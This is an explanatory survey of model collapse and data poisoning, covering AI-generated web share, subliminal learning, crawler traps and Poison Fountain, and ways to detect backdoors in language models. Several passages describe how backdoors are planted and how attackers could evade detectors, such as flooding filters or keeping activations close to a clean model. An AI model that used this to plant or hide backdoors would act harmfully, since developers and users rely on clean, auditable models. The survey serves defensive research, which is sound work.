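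Subliminal learning is poisoning only if someone intends to make the student misbehave. A developer might generate practice problems with a model that has an undiscovered bad habit, and a student built on the same base model could pick up the habit from those problems, even though they are correct and look harmless. If someone gave the teacher that habit on purpose and released the problems for others to train on, this would be poisoning, even though every problem was correct.

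### Whether the distinction still holds

Most of these cases belong in the bottom row of the table of origin and intent, because a model produced the data. A case counts as intentional if anyone arranged for the data to do harm, at any point before training. A developer may use a poisoned teacher in good faith, but the person who poisoned it has still attacked the student. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a backdoored teacher on a third-party platform to attack students trained from it.

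The origin of training data can be harder to classify than the intent behind it. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) manipulated the images that a clean teacher labelled for a student, so that the teacher gave them the wrong label. The student learned a backdoor that the teacher did not have, from training data that combined the attacker's images with the clean teacher's labels.

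| Case | Who made the data | Did anyone mean harm? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading attack (Liang and colleagues) | A poisoned model | Yes | Poisoning that passes from model to model |
| Malicious choices (Wei and Zhang) | A model, with users selecting | Yes | Poisoning that grows through the loop |
| Honest choices (Wei and Zhang) | A model, with users selecting | No | Collapse, if loss of variety is enough |
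| Accidental subliminal learning | A model with an unnoticed trait | No | Neither |
| Deliberate subliminal learning | A model with a planted trait | Yes | Poisoning |
| Manipulated images (Ma) | An attacker and a clean model | Yes | Poisoning |

Collapse and poisoning remain different causes of damage, but they no longer work as separate categories for incidents. It helps to ask what would have happened without the attacker, and what would have happened after only one round of training on generated data. In the spreading attack, there would be no planted content without the attacker, and one round is enough to pass that content to another model. Further rounds give the attack more models to infect, but the harm does not come from lost information. This is almost the reverse of collapse, because the planted content survives round after round when other rare content would tend to disappear.

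Most of the damage in the curation attack required both malicious choices and repeated training on the model's own output. Without the attacker, the model would still have narrowed, though towards airplanes. After only one round, the attacker would have lowered the average score only modestly.

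## What has been observed on the web and in deployed models

Researchers control what goes into each round of training in laboratory experiments, but nobody controls the mixture on the public web. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much of the web was written by models, then look for damage in the models trained on it. They have found a great deal of generated text and a small amount of deliberately planted material. No deployed model has been publicly confirmed to have collapsed through recursive training or to have been damaged by an outsider poisoning the web.

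### How much of the web models have written

The largest measurement comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text. In the last snapshot, about 24% of such pages contained text a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

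These figures depend on how often the detectors make mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages that contained English. They assumed that hardly any generated text was online before 2022, so they counted any page flagged from that period as a false alarm. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. In tests on labelled examples, it caught about 72% of fully generated English text, but only 36% of generated text in other languages.

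A simple count of flagged pages therefore includes some human writing and misses some generated text. For a single detector, the basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

If Open Pangram flagged 20% of English-only pages, for example, the true share would be (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. If it caught only 36% of generated text, the same number of flags would imply a true share of about 49%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation, which estimates the error rates and the share together and lets the error rates vary between kinds of page. Their estimates for other languages are the least certain, because the labelled examples cover only some languages and come from 2023 models.

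Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Pew also ran Open Pangram, using 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages from August 2026.

Pew did not correct for detector errors, but this explains little of the gap. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and a detection rate of 72%, the correction would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. The two teams also set the detector's threshold differently. Pew ran the detector on all the body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and similar material and left out short pages. Any of these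 choices could matter, but it's unclear which one does, so the share for the English-language web remains uncertain by a factor of about three.

Both figures include pages written long before chatbots existed. Among pages in Pew's July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. However, only 10% to 15% of the pages in a snapshot carry a date, and they are not a random selection. Dolezal and colleagues also found a figure of about 35% for English-language websites newly published by mid-2025. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and a commercial Pangram detector, as The Decoder reports in *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

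Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about 50% of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles from Common Crawl. To measure how often the detectors missed generated text, it had three recent models write 2,000 articles each. It did not test the detectors on articles that a model drafted and a person then edited. An earlier Graphite study used a single detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), and its estimates were about three percentage points higher.

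| Study | Pages measured | Detector and errors | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language, August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English-language pages, July 2026 | One detector, uncorrected, about 1% false positives | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | As above | 35% |
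| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | One detector | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | Three detectors, each with under 2% false positives and, on average, under 2% misses | 50%, counting only mainly generated articles |

Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-generated share of the whole web is growing faster than before. A steady stream of new pages, half of them AI-generated, would keep raising the overall share, but not at an increasing rate. The faster growth may come from pages that Graphite left out because they are not articles, such as small-business sites.

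This would fit with where Visokay and colleagues found the growth. They ranked domains into groups by how many well-linked domains link to them. The two least-linked groups, which include most small businesses and personal sites, held about 70% of pages and accounted for 79% of the increase. By August 2026, the share was 27.5% in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked one. It was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers.

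A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites would therefore collect less generated text than the overall figure suggests. But access to human writing is also shrinking. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, a widely used web dataset, closed completely to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. If sites written by people are more likely to close than sites filled by chatbots, generated text will make up a larger share of what crawlers collect than of the web as a whole.

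These measurements offer some encouragement about collapse, because people still write a large share of new text. Wang and colleagues proved that a model can keep approaching the real distribution if fresh real data continue to arrive. But the measured shares can't be put directly into their formula. A page can count as AI text because a model edited it, and AI text online comes from many different models, whereas the proof concerns a model trained on its own predecessors' output.

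### Looking for a model that has collapsed

There are expert opinions but no measurements on whether any deployed model has become worse because it trained on generated text from the web. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Yarin Gal, who worked with Shumailov on the OPT-125m experiment, calls collapse an important consideration but not an imminent disaster. He points out that people don't post everything a chatbot gives them and tend to leave out what is false or makes no sense. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the accumulation experiments, says that generated text on the web is mixed in with human text instead of replacing it, which slows the degradation. Gal and Koyejo largely agree on this question, although the studies they contributed to are often cited against each other.

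Newer models have also continued to do better than older ones on standard tests, even though generated text has spread. This is good evidence against late collapse, which would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against early collapse, because better training methods and more computing power could raise a model's average score even if the model lost rare facts and would have scored higher still with cleaner data. Koyejo warns that losing the tail could make minority groups disappear entirely, because they are a small part of the data, but he says this has not been well studied.

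Recursive training is one possible cause of repetitive chatbot answers, such as ten short stories with much the same plot, but preference training and a low sampling temperature are more ordinary causes. People sometimes take any such repetition as a sign of collapse. In preference training, developers reward the model for answers that people rate highly, which teaches it to concentrate on a few safe ways of responding. This can happen in a single round and with no generated text from the web. A low sampling temperature makes even a model with a rich vocabulary sound monotonous.

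These causes can be told apart in principle:

- If the sampling settings are responsible, variety returns when someone raises the temperature, because the model itself hasn't changed.
- If preference training is responsible, the base model, as it was after pretraining and before that step, still has the variety.
- If recursive training is responsible, the base model has lost it too, and has lost more of it than the base models before it.

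Even the last pattern would need a control, since a developer usually changes the model's size, the filters and the mix of sources between versions. The convincing control would be a model trained in the same way on the same data without the generated text. Hardly anyone outside the large companies could make this comparison. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that many intermediate versions of big models are not public, and gave this as one reason for the lack of research on how collapse affects diversity.

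Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text and found support for two: online writing has become narrower in meaning and more positive in tone. One would expect this if many people publish the output of a few similar chatbots. The narrowing could make future training data less varied, but it doesn't show that any model trained on these web pages has become narrower.

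### Whether outsiders can reach a training set

Most poisoning experiments began with the bad data already in the training set, so they did not show whether an attacker could get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this with large image datasets. Such a dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains had expired since the list was made, so anyone could buy them and choose what later users would download. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for about $60. For LAION-400M, that would be about 40,000 images.

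This showed that the attack was feasible, not that anyone had carried it out. The attack relied on images changing between the time someone listed them and the time someone else downloaded them. The maintainer of a list can largely prevent this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, so that users can reject any file that has since changed. A fingerprint doesn't help if the file was already bad when the maintainer listed it.

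The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian sites that republish propaganda in many languages, and critics have accused it of trying to influence chatbots as well as readers. Chatbots have repeated some of its claims, but this doesn't show that the claims were in their training data, because many chatbots search the web while they answer. If a chatbot links to one of the network's articles, it probably found the article through search, and its training data may be free of the network's propaganda. Asking again with search switched off would be a better test. If the chatbot still repeated a false claim, that would show the claim was in its training data, but not that the network had put it there, since the model could have learned it from another site that repeated it.

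### Artists' image tools

Nightshade is the best-known poisoning tool in public use. University researchers designed it for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. It makes small changes to a picture that are meant to teach a model the wrong association for a word. In its designers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a particular prompt. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days.

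Nightshade counts as poisoning even when an artist uses it only defensively, because it alters images to make a model trained on them fail. Glaze, a related tool, is harder to classify because its main purpose is to stop a model from copying an artist's style.

The number of downloads shows how many people wanted Nightshade, but not how many altered pictures ended up in a training set or whether they did any harm. Zhang and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which protections of this kind became weaker when the people training the model adapted to them or simply enlarged the pictures first. A developer may routinely take steps like enlarging pictures without knowing that any have been altered.

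### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Some website owners feed nonsense text to AI companies' crawlers. They use a crawler trap, or tarpit, which is a program that answers a crawler with an endless maze of linked pages. Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, fills these pages using a Markov chain, a simple text generator that picks each word based on the few words before it, so short stretches look plausible but the text as a whole makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a similar trap, Iocaine, wastes a crawler's time. Their test crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests, but in the trap it reached their limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses left to visit.

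Poison Fountain, a service that appeared in December 2025, is aimed more directly at models. Website owners forward crawlers to it, and it responds to each request with new text or code containing deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 68%, such as an invented fact or code with broken logic. They found no errors in the rest, so the service often produces usable data.

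The campaign seems to depend heavily on one person. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in the Reddit community devoted to it and released 11 versions between February and June 2026. Poisoning is also a small part of what opponents of AI discuss. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts about concrete actions against AI, and only 4.6% concerned data poisoning, though that figure excludes most posts about Nightshade, which they counted with the other image tools.

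They then checked how much of this material had reached Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had identified on Reddit:

| Source | Distinct documents stored |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 |

Two other sites belonging to Iocaine's developer added another 4,353, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their main count because no Reddit post had mentioned them.

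Developers filter an archive before training on it. Filters removed most of the trap pages that Zhang and colleagues generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine, but kept a much larger share of the blogger's pages. A public filtering procedure for code kept Poison Fountain's code almost as often as real code. The filters checked a document's form, not whether it was correct. Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released dataset for pretraining language models, and found one page from Nepenthes. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so the search could not have found any of its output.

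The one page in FineWeb is the firmest evidence that deliberately served nonsense has entered a training set, but it is far too little to matter. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain aren't directly comparable to the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in laboratory models. Those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's mistakes are about many different things and so don't add up in the same way. The 14 are also only what Common Crawl stored from the service's own address. Pages that other websites forward from it would appear under those websites' addresses, and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

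Poison Fountain counts as poisoning because it is designed to poison models, whether or not it works. Crawler traps are harder to classify because their owners may have different aims. Zhang and colleagues describe the traps' purpose as using up a crawler's time and bandwidth. Someone who installs one for that reason is attacking the crawler, not the model, and any nonsense that later reaches a training set is a side effect. If another owner installs the same program hoping to ruin a model, that is poisoning, even though both sites could serve exactly the same page.

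The traps are not an example of collapse either. Their text is generated, but by a Markov chain that was trained once on old books and is not part of a feedback loop. The text could enter such a loop if a language model learned from it and passed on some of its oddities, but the harm would have started with text that was never meant to make sense.

### What observation cannot settle

Most of these uncertainties exist because the companies that run the most widely used models rarely disclose what they trained on. Outsiders study Common Crawl and FineWeb instead. From these they can learn what data was available to a developer, but not what the developer kept, how often the model was trained on it, or what other data the developer used.

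Intent is no easier to observe, since malicious and mistaken pages can look the same. Zhang and colleagues could recognise Poison Fountain's output because its developer advertises the service. Someone trying to harm a model in secret would have no reason to do that. The service also writes new text each time, so searching for copies won't find its pages elsewhere.

The lack of a confirmed case is therefore stronger evidence against broad collapse than against a backdoor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a widely used model has a certain fault, and then nobody finds it. If people would have noticed the fault 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. If they would have noticed it only 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 49%. Broad collapse is closer to the first situation, because it would affect answers on many subjects and millions of people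 use these models every day. A backdoor is closer to the second, because it stays hidden from everyone who doesn't happen to use the trigger.

Early collapse lies somewhere in between. If a model lost information about a rarely used antidote, only the few people who asked about it would fail to get an answer, and most of them would probably assume the model had never learned it.

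## How each kind of damage is detected

Developers can look for damage in a trained model, or in its data before training starts. Collapse changes much of a model's output at least slightly, so statistics over many outputs can reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because it leaves nearly all of the output unchanged. A developer has to pick out a few poisoned documents among millions, or guess a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

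### Signs of collapse in a model

Xie and Hu list several signs of collapse to track from one generation to the next. The most common tokens become more probable, the output has lower entropy and fewer distinct word sequences, and accuracy on rare subjects declines. Most of these signs change only slightly during early collapse, though they are easy to calculate and Xie and Hu call them straightforward to monitor.

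Developers can measure the variety of word sequences in a model's output by the fraction of four-word sequences that are unique, as Liu and Han did. The samples compared have to be the same size, because a longer one repeats more phrases. This measure can detect a model that keeps telling the same story, but not one that writes varied nonsense.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. If the medicines model recommends four painkillers equally often, the entropy of its recommendations is 2 bits. If it starts recommending one of them 91% of the time and the others 3% each, the entropy falls to about 0.58 bits, which is easy to detect. But if the model stops giving the antidote that is the answer once in 100,000 times, the entropy of its answers changes by less than 0.0002 bits.

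Developers therefore have to test rare subjects directly, using questions they wrote before any loss occurred. They also need enough questions to tell a real loss from chance. If accuracy on rare drugs falls from 80% to 70%, a 50-question test can't reliably detect the drop, because scores on a test that short often differ by ten points through chance. With 500 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

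Developers can also keep one reference model trained on real data and measure the perplexity it assigns to each new model's text. Narrow, repetitive output lowers this score, while invented or garbled output raises it. The spread of scores is therefore more informative than the average, which can stay level while both problems get worse. Shumailov and colleagues scored text from later generations with their first model and saw both changes at once. The reference model has to stay fixed because a newer one might share the faults it is supposed to reveal.

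### Detecting generated text

Screening shows how much generated text the training data contains, but not whether that text would harm the model. Most detectors rely on language models' tendency to favour likely words. *SynthSentry* reviews several of these detectors. GLTR shows how highly a reference model ranks each word of a passage. DetectGPT makes small changes to the passage and checks how much less probable it becomes, because generated text tends to be more probable than slightly altered versions of it. Binoculars, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues ran on web pages, compares the perplexity of a passage under two closely related models.

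A watermark is a signal that a model's developer builds into its output. In a common design, the generator uses the preceding token and a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as "green", and then slightly favours green tokens. Anyone with the key can count them. Without a watermark, a passage of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a count of 140 would be almost impossible. Such a count is stronger evidence than a detector's estimate. However, the method works only for models whose developers added a watermark and let others check for it, and heavy rewriting can remove the signal.

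Myakala, Namburi and colleagues designed *SynthSentry* to screen a whole collection of documents of unknown origin instead of judging each one separately. It uses three statistics:

- Lexical diversity is the share of different words in a text, which tends to fall in generated text.
- The tail statistic describes how quickly word sequences become rarer as one moves down a list from the most to the least common.
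- The third statistic is how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a document is. They tend to disagree more about human writing.

The tool compares these with a reference sample of text from before generated text became common. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance,

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where f holds the collection's three statistics, μ their averages in the reference sample and Σ their variances and covariances. The formula measures how unusual the collection is, relative to the normal variation in clean text, without counting overlapping evidence twice.

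| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking collections by their synthetic share | 36 sets of 20 documents, mixed from clean sentences and repetitive templates | Rank correlation of 0.930, compared with 0.969 for lexical diversity alone |
| Telling generated documents from clean ones | 12 of each, for each of four small models | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96 |
| False alarms on clean text, with a target of 5% | 30 documents in each of six domains | 4.4% to 6.7% |
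| Removing the most suspicious data before training | 37 small batches containing eight invented facts | No benefit, and some facts lost once 75% of the batches were gone |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm result depended on careful calibration. With a simpler way of setting the threshold, the tool flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic documents.

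These tests are too small and artificial to show whether the tool would work on a web crawl. Lexical diversity worked better alone than combined with the other two statistics, but the repetitive templates made the generated text easy to detect this way, and Myakala and colleagues expect a detector that relied on it to fail on fluent generated text. Most of the "legal" and "clinical" documents also came from templates. None of the generated text came from a repeated loop, so the score may respond to any generated text, whether or not it would lead to collapse. The researchers have not yet compared the tool with existing detectors such as Binoculars, or tested it on writing by non-native speakers, which may be naturally less varied. They also assume that nobody is trying to fool the tool, but someone who knew the three statistics could write synthetic text that kept them normal.

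### Inspecting data for poison

Many early attacks on classifiers aimed to lower overall accuracy, and an ordinary test would expose them. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, describe an attack in which a single poisoned example raised a classifier's error to between 15% and 20%. Targeted poison and backdoors leave test scores almost unchanged, so developers have to examine the data more closely.

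Developers can look for outliers, documents unlike the rest. This can catch pages of gibberish, but not a fluent page that gives the wrong drug dose. They can also look for duplication. If an odd phrase appears in 250 otherwise unrelated documents, and similar text follows it every time, someone may have planted it. But slogans and licence notices repeat similarly, and an attacker can vary everything except the trigger phrase. Developers can also estimate each document's influence on a particular output. This can trace a bad answer back to the pages that contributed to it, but only after someone has seen the answer.

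Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, claim that an effective attack can always be detected. Their Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on known clean data with a model trained on the suspect data. For each model, the test calculates a p-value for every possible label of a given image. The p-value is the fraction of known examples that fit their own labels no better than the image fits the label being tested. The test keeps the labels whose p-values exceed a threshold ε, and it flags the image if the two models have no kept labels in common.

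Suppose an attacker's trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, and the threshold ε is 0.05. The clean model gives "stop" a p-value of 0.80 and "speed limit" 0.01, so it accepts only "stop". The poisoned model gives "stop" 0.02 and "speed limit" 0.90, so it accepts only "speed limit". The test flags the image because the models accept no label in common. If the two datasets were independent and both clean, the chance of such a disagreement would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75%.

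The proof depends heavily on its definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the poisoned model accepts the attacker's label and no other, while the clean model rejects that label. Any attack that meets this definition produces the disagreement automatically. An attack that doesn't meet it can still fool the model most of the time, as the first row of the table shows. The researchers tested 500 images with the trigger and 500 without, from CIFAR-10 and from GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. These results use a threshold of 0.05.

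| Dataset | Poison share | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test detected strong attacks well but did poorly on weaker ones that still mostly worked. It also detected 91% of attacks of a subtler kind, Witches' Brew, which makes small changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies a different, unaltered image.

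The method would be hard to use on a language model. The theory assumes a finite list of labels, and a model that writes text has no such list. The method also requires clean data to start from, which a developer who relies on web crawls may not have. The researchers supplied the triggered images themselves, but someone who didn't know the trigger would have to rely on it appearing in the inputs they tested.

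### Looking inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99 and without knowledge of the trigger. But those were laboratory models with deliberately planted backdoors, and the paper warns that the signal may be absent in another family of models or in a model that an attacker has trained to evade the probe. Such a probe also detects the backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for showing beforehand that it has no backdoor.

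A backdoor may use the same components as the model's normal behavior, so a search for components used only by the backdoor could miss it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models with up to 24 billion parameters, in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output to another language. The attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language.

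*BackFlush* (2026) proposes detecting a backdoor by adding a new one and watching how easily the model learns it. In tests on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the initial loss was lower if the model already had a backdoor. To use this test, the developer would need to know what loss to expect from a clean model.

### Searching for the trigger

*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce training text, looks for recurring phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it mainly finds fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

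*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested unprompted sampling on a backdoor triggered by users who seem obsessed with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, a question about a Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor. A comparison between two models ranked that text second, which would give an investigator a useful lead. But the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, and the question would not have triggered the backdoor.

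Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, ran a much larger test. They fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and clean ones for comparison. They assumed that an auditor has the weights and knows what misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and doesn't know the trigger.

Their simplest method tests tokens one at a time. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

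This result is stronger evidence that a trigger can be recognised than that one can be found, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates. They also inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. An auditor could feasibly try every token in a model's vocabulary, but even 24,000 tokens can form about 14 trillion three-token phrases. Hughes and colleagues also tried methods that use the model's gradients to improve a candidate phrase step by step, but these never recovered the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports more success with a newer search method, whose advantage over older methods was particularly large for a three-token trigger.

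Many of the phrases that these searches find are jailbreaks, inputs that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. In one backdoored Llama model, the median wrong candidate produced harmful answers 53% of the time. A Qwen model was supposed to label harmful prompts as unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it label them safe. Hughes and colleagues reasonably suggest that such a model is itself suspicious, but it could also be merely fragile.

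One paper separates triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the model's refusal behaviour, as encoded in its weights, responds to small changes in the input. A trigger bypasses the refusal and weakens this response. Keeping only the candidates that weakened it by at least a fifth removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. The result is preliminary because the figure behind it averages the triggers over several kinds of attack, and the paper gives two different thresholds.

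Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points, while scores on other benchmarks changed by only a few. They recommend monitoring TruthfulQA scores as a basic defence. But they measured the shift against a matching clean model, which their auditor doesn't have.

Some backdoors have no trigger phrase. One group of models in the test spoke negatively of a famous person whenever he came up, and an auditor would think to check for this only if they suspected he was the target. Targeted audits try to cover such cases by questioning a model about likely targets, such as politicians, companies or widely used drugs. Auditors may not need to guess the exact target. In one Llama model, the researchers planted a backdoor for references to Joe Biden, and references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it.

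Other researchers have tried to recover the subject of a backdoor from the model itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched the internals of models for triggers that carry meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

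An attacker can also try to hide a backdoor from detection methods that rely on the model's internals. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activations on ordinary inputs close to those of the original model. Backdoors meant to produce negative comments still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training had ruined. Backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly failed, so trying to hide a backdoor can make it less effective. The researchers did not report whether the surviving backdoors were harder to detect.

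### What the same error rates mean for each problem

The number of bad documents matters as much as the quality of the detector. Suppose a developer has 260 million documents and a detector that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. At 1,000 tokens each, the documents would match the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the Souly experiments. The table compares the detector's results for 78 million generated documents, 30% of the collection, with its results for 250 poisoned ones, which were enough to poison models in those experiments.

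| | Generated text | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Documents to find | 78 million | 250 |
| Caught | 70.2 million | 225 |
| Missed | 7.8 million | 25 |
| False alarms | 182,000 | about 260,000 |
| Flagged documents that are real finds | 99.7% | 0.09% |

If the developer discards everything flagged, the generated share falls from 30% to about 4%. Real detectors would do worse. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72% of generated English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human text. At those rates, the share would fall to about 11%, and the developer would lose 8 million human documents.

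Discarding the documents flagged as poison loses little data, since they make up only 0.1% of the collection, and the 25 poisoned documents that remain would probably be too few to plant the backdoor. But a developer could not tell from the 260,000 flags whether an attack had taken place, because a clean collection would produce about as many. Only about one flagged document in 1,160 is poisoned, and a person who spent a minute on each would need more than 4,300 hours to check them all. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 1.2 million.

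An attacker who expects this filter can plant 2,500 documents, of which 250 would get through. The 90% rate may also be misleading, because documents from one attacker tend to resemble one another. If the detector misses one, it may miss nearly all of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could test each document before publishing it.

The table applies the same error rates to both problems, but no single detector would work for both. A detector of generated text would not flag a false dose typed by a person, and a poison detector should not flag harmless chatbot prose.

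### Diagnosing a degraded model

Suppose the medicines model has started to give worse answers. The experiments suggest a sequence of checks, although nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. Put the same questions to earlier versions, with the same sampling settings. A decline over several versions suggests collapse. A sudden drop suggests that something changed in the latest round, which could be poison, a new filter or a software fault.
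2. Score common and rare drugs separately. Losses across many rare drugs point to early collapse, while one wrong drug among many correct ones points to poison or an honest error.
3. Question the model closely about the subjects it gets wrong, changing the wording, names and context. A collapsed model is more likely to be vague or to fall back on a common drug. A poisoned one is more likely to repeat the same false claim, perhaps only when a certain phrase is present.
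4. Use provenance records to find out which sources were new before the decline, and which models wrote any generated text in them.
5. Retrain without the suspect source, starting from a version that never saw it. Train a second model without an equal amount of randomly chosen data. If only the first recovers, the source was probably responsible.

When the suspect source is generated text, the developer can also help separate the two causes by having a trusted model answer the same prompts, then training on those answers instead. If the damage returns, generated text of this kind is probably the problem. If it doesn't, the fault lay in something specific to the original source, such as a poisoned teacher model. This test doesn't show whether anyone meant harm.

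The sequence can't begin until somebody notices a problem, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor that nobody has triggered. The first check can mislead in both directions. Earlier versions may have learned from the same poisoned pages and would then all give the same wrong answer. An attack can also build up slowly, as in Wei and Zhang's experiment, and generated text can do much of its damage in one round, as it did to the medical vocabulary in He and colleagues' hospital notes.

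Retraining a large model is expensive, and a smaller model may not reproduce the fault. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor, for example, rarely worked in their smallest model. Retraining can also miss a poisoned source. If an attacker has spread 2,500 poisoned documents evenly over five sources, removing one source still leaves 2,000 of them. The model would not recover, and the developer might conclude that the removed source was harmless.

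## Why the two need different defences

Developers prevent collapse mainly by keeping enough accurate and varied data in the training loop. To defend against poisoning, they have to limit what outsiders can add to the data or how much a few bad documents can change the model. Some measures help with both problems, but several that protect against one do nothing about the other or make it worse.

### Keeping and adding real data

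The simplest protection against collapse is to add each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, which keeps the error bounded in linear regression. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this also worked for a diffusion model that generates the shapes of drug molecules. The model's error on real molecules stayed roughly level over eight rounds. But they also cite an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different kind of image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even when its data accumulated. They don't know why the results differ.

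Developers can also add new real data in every round. Wang and colleagues proved that a model can then keep approaching the real distribution. They also cite an experiment by Briesch and colleagues in which a language model trained on both its own output and new real data stayed largely coherent, but its output became less varied over the rounds.

Older generated data is a poor substitute for real data. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared training sets that included output from several earlier models with sets that included only the latest model's output. When the size of the training set was limited, adding the earlier models' output had little effect on collapse.

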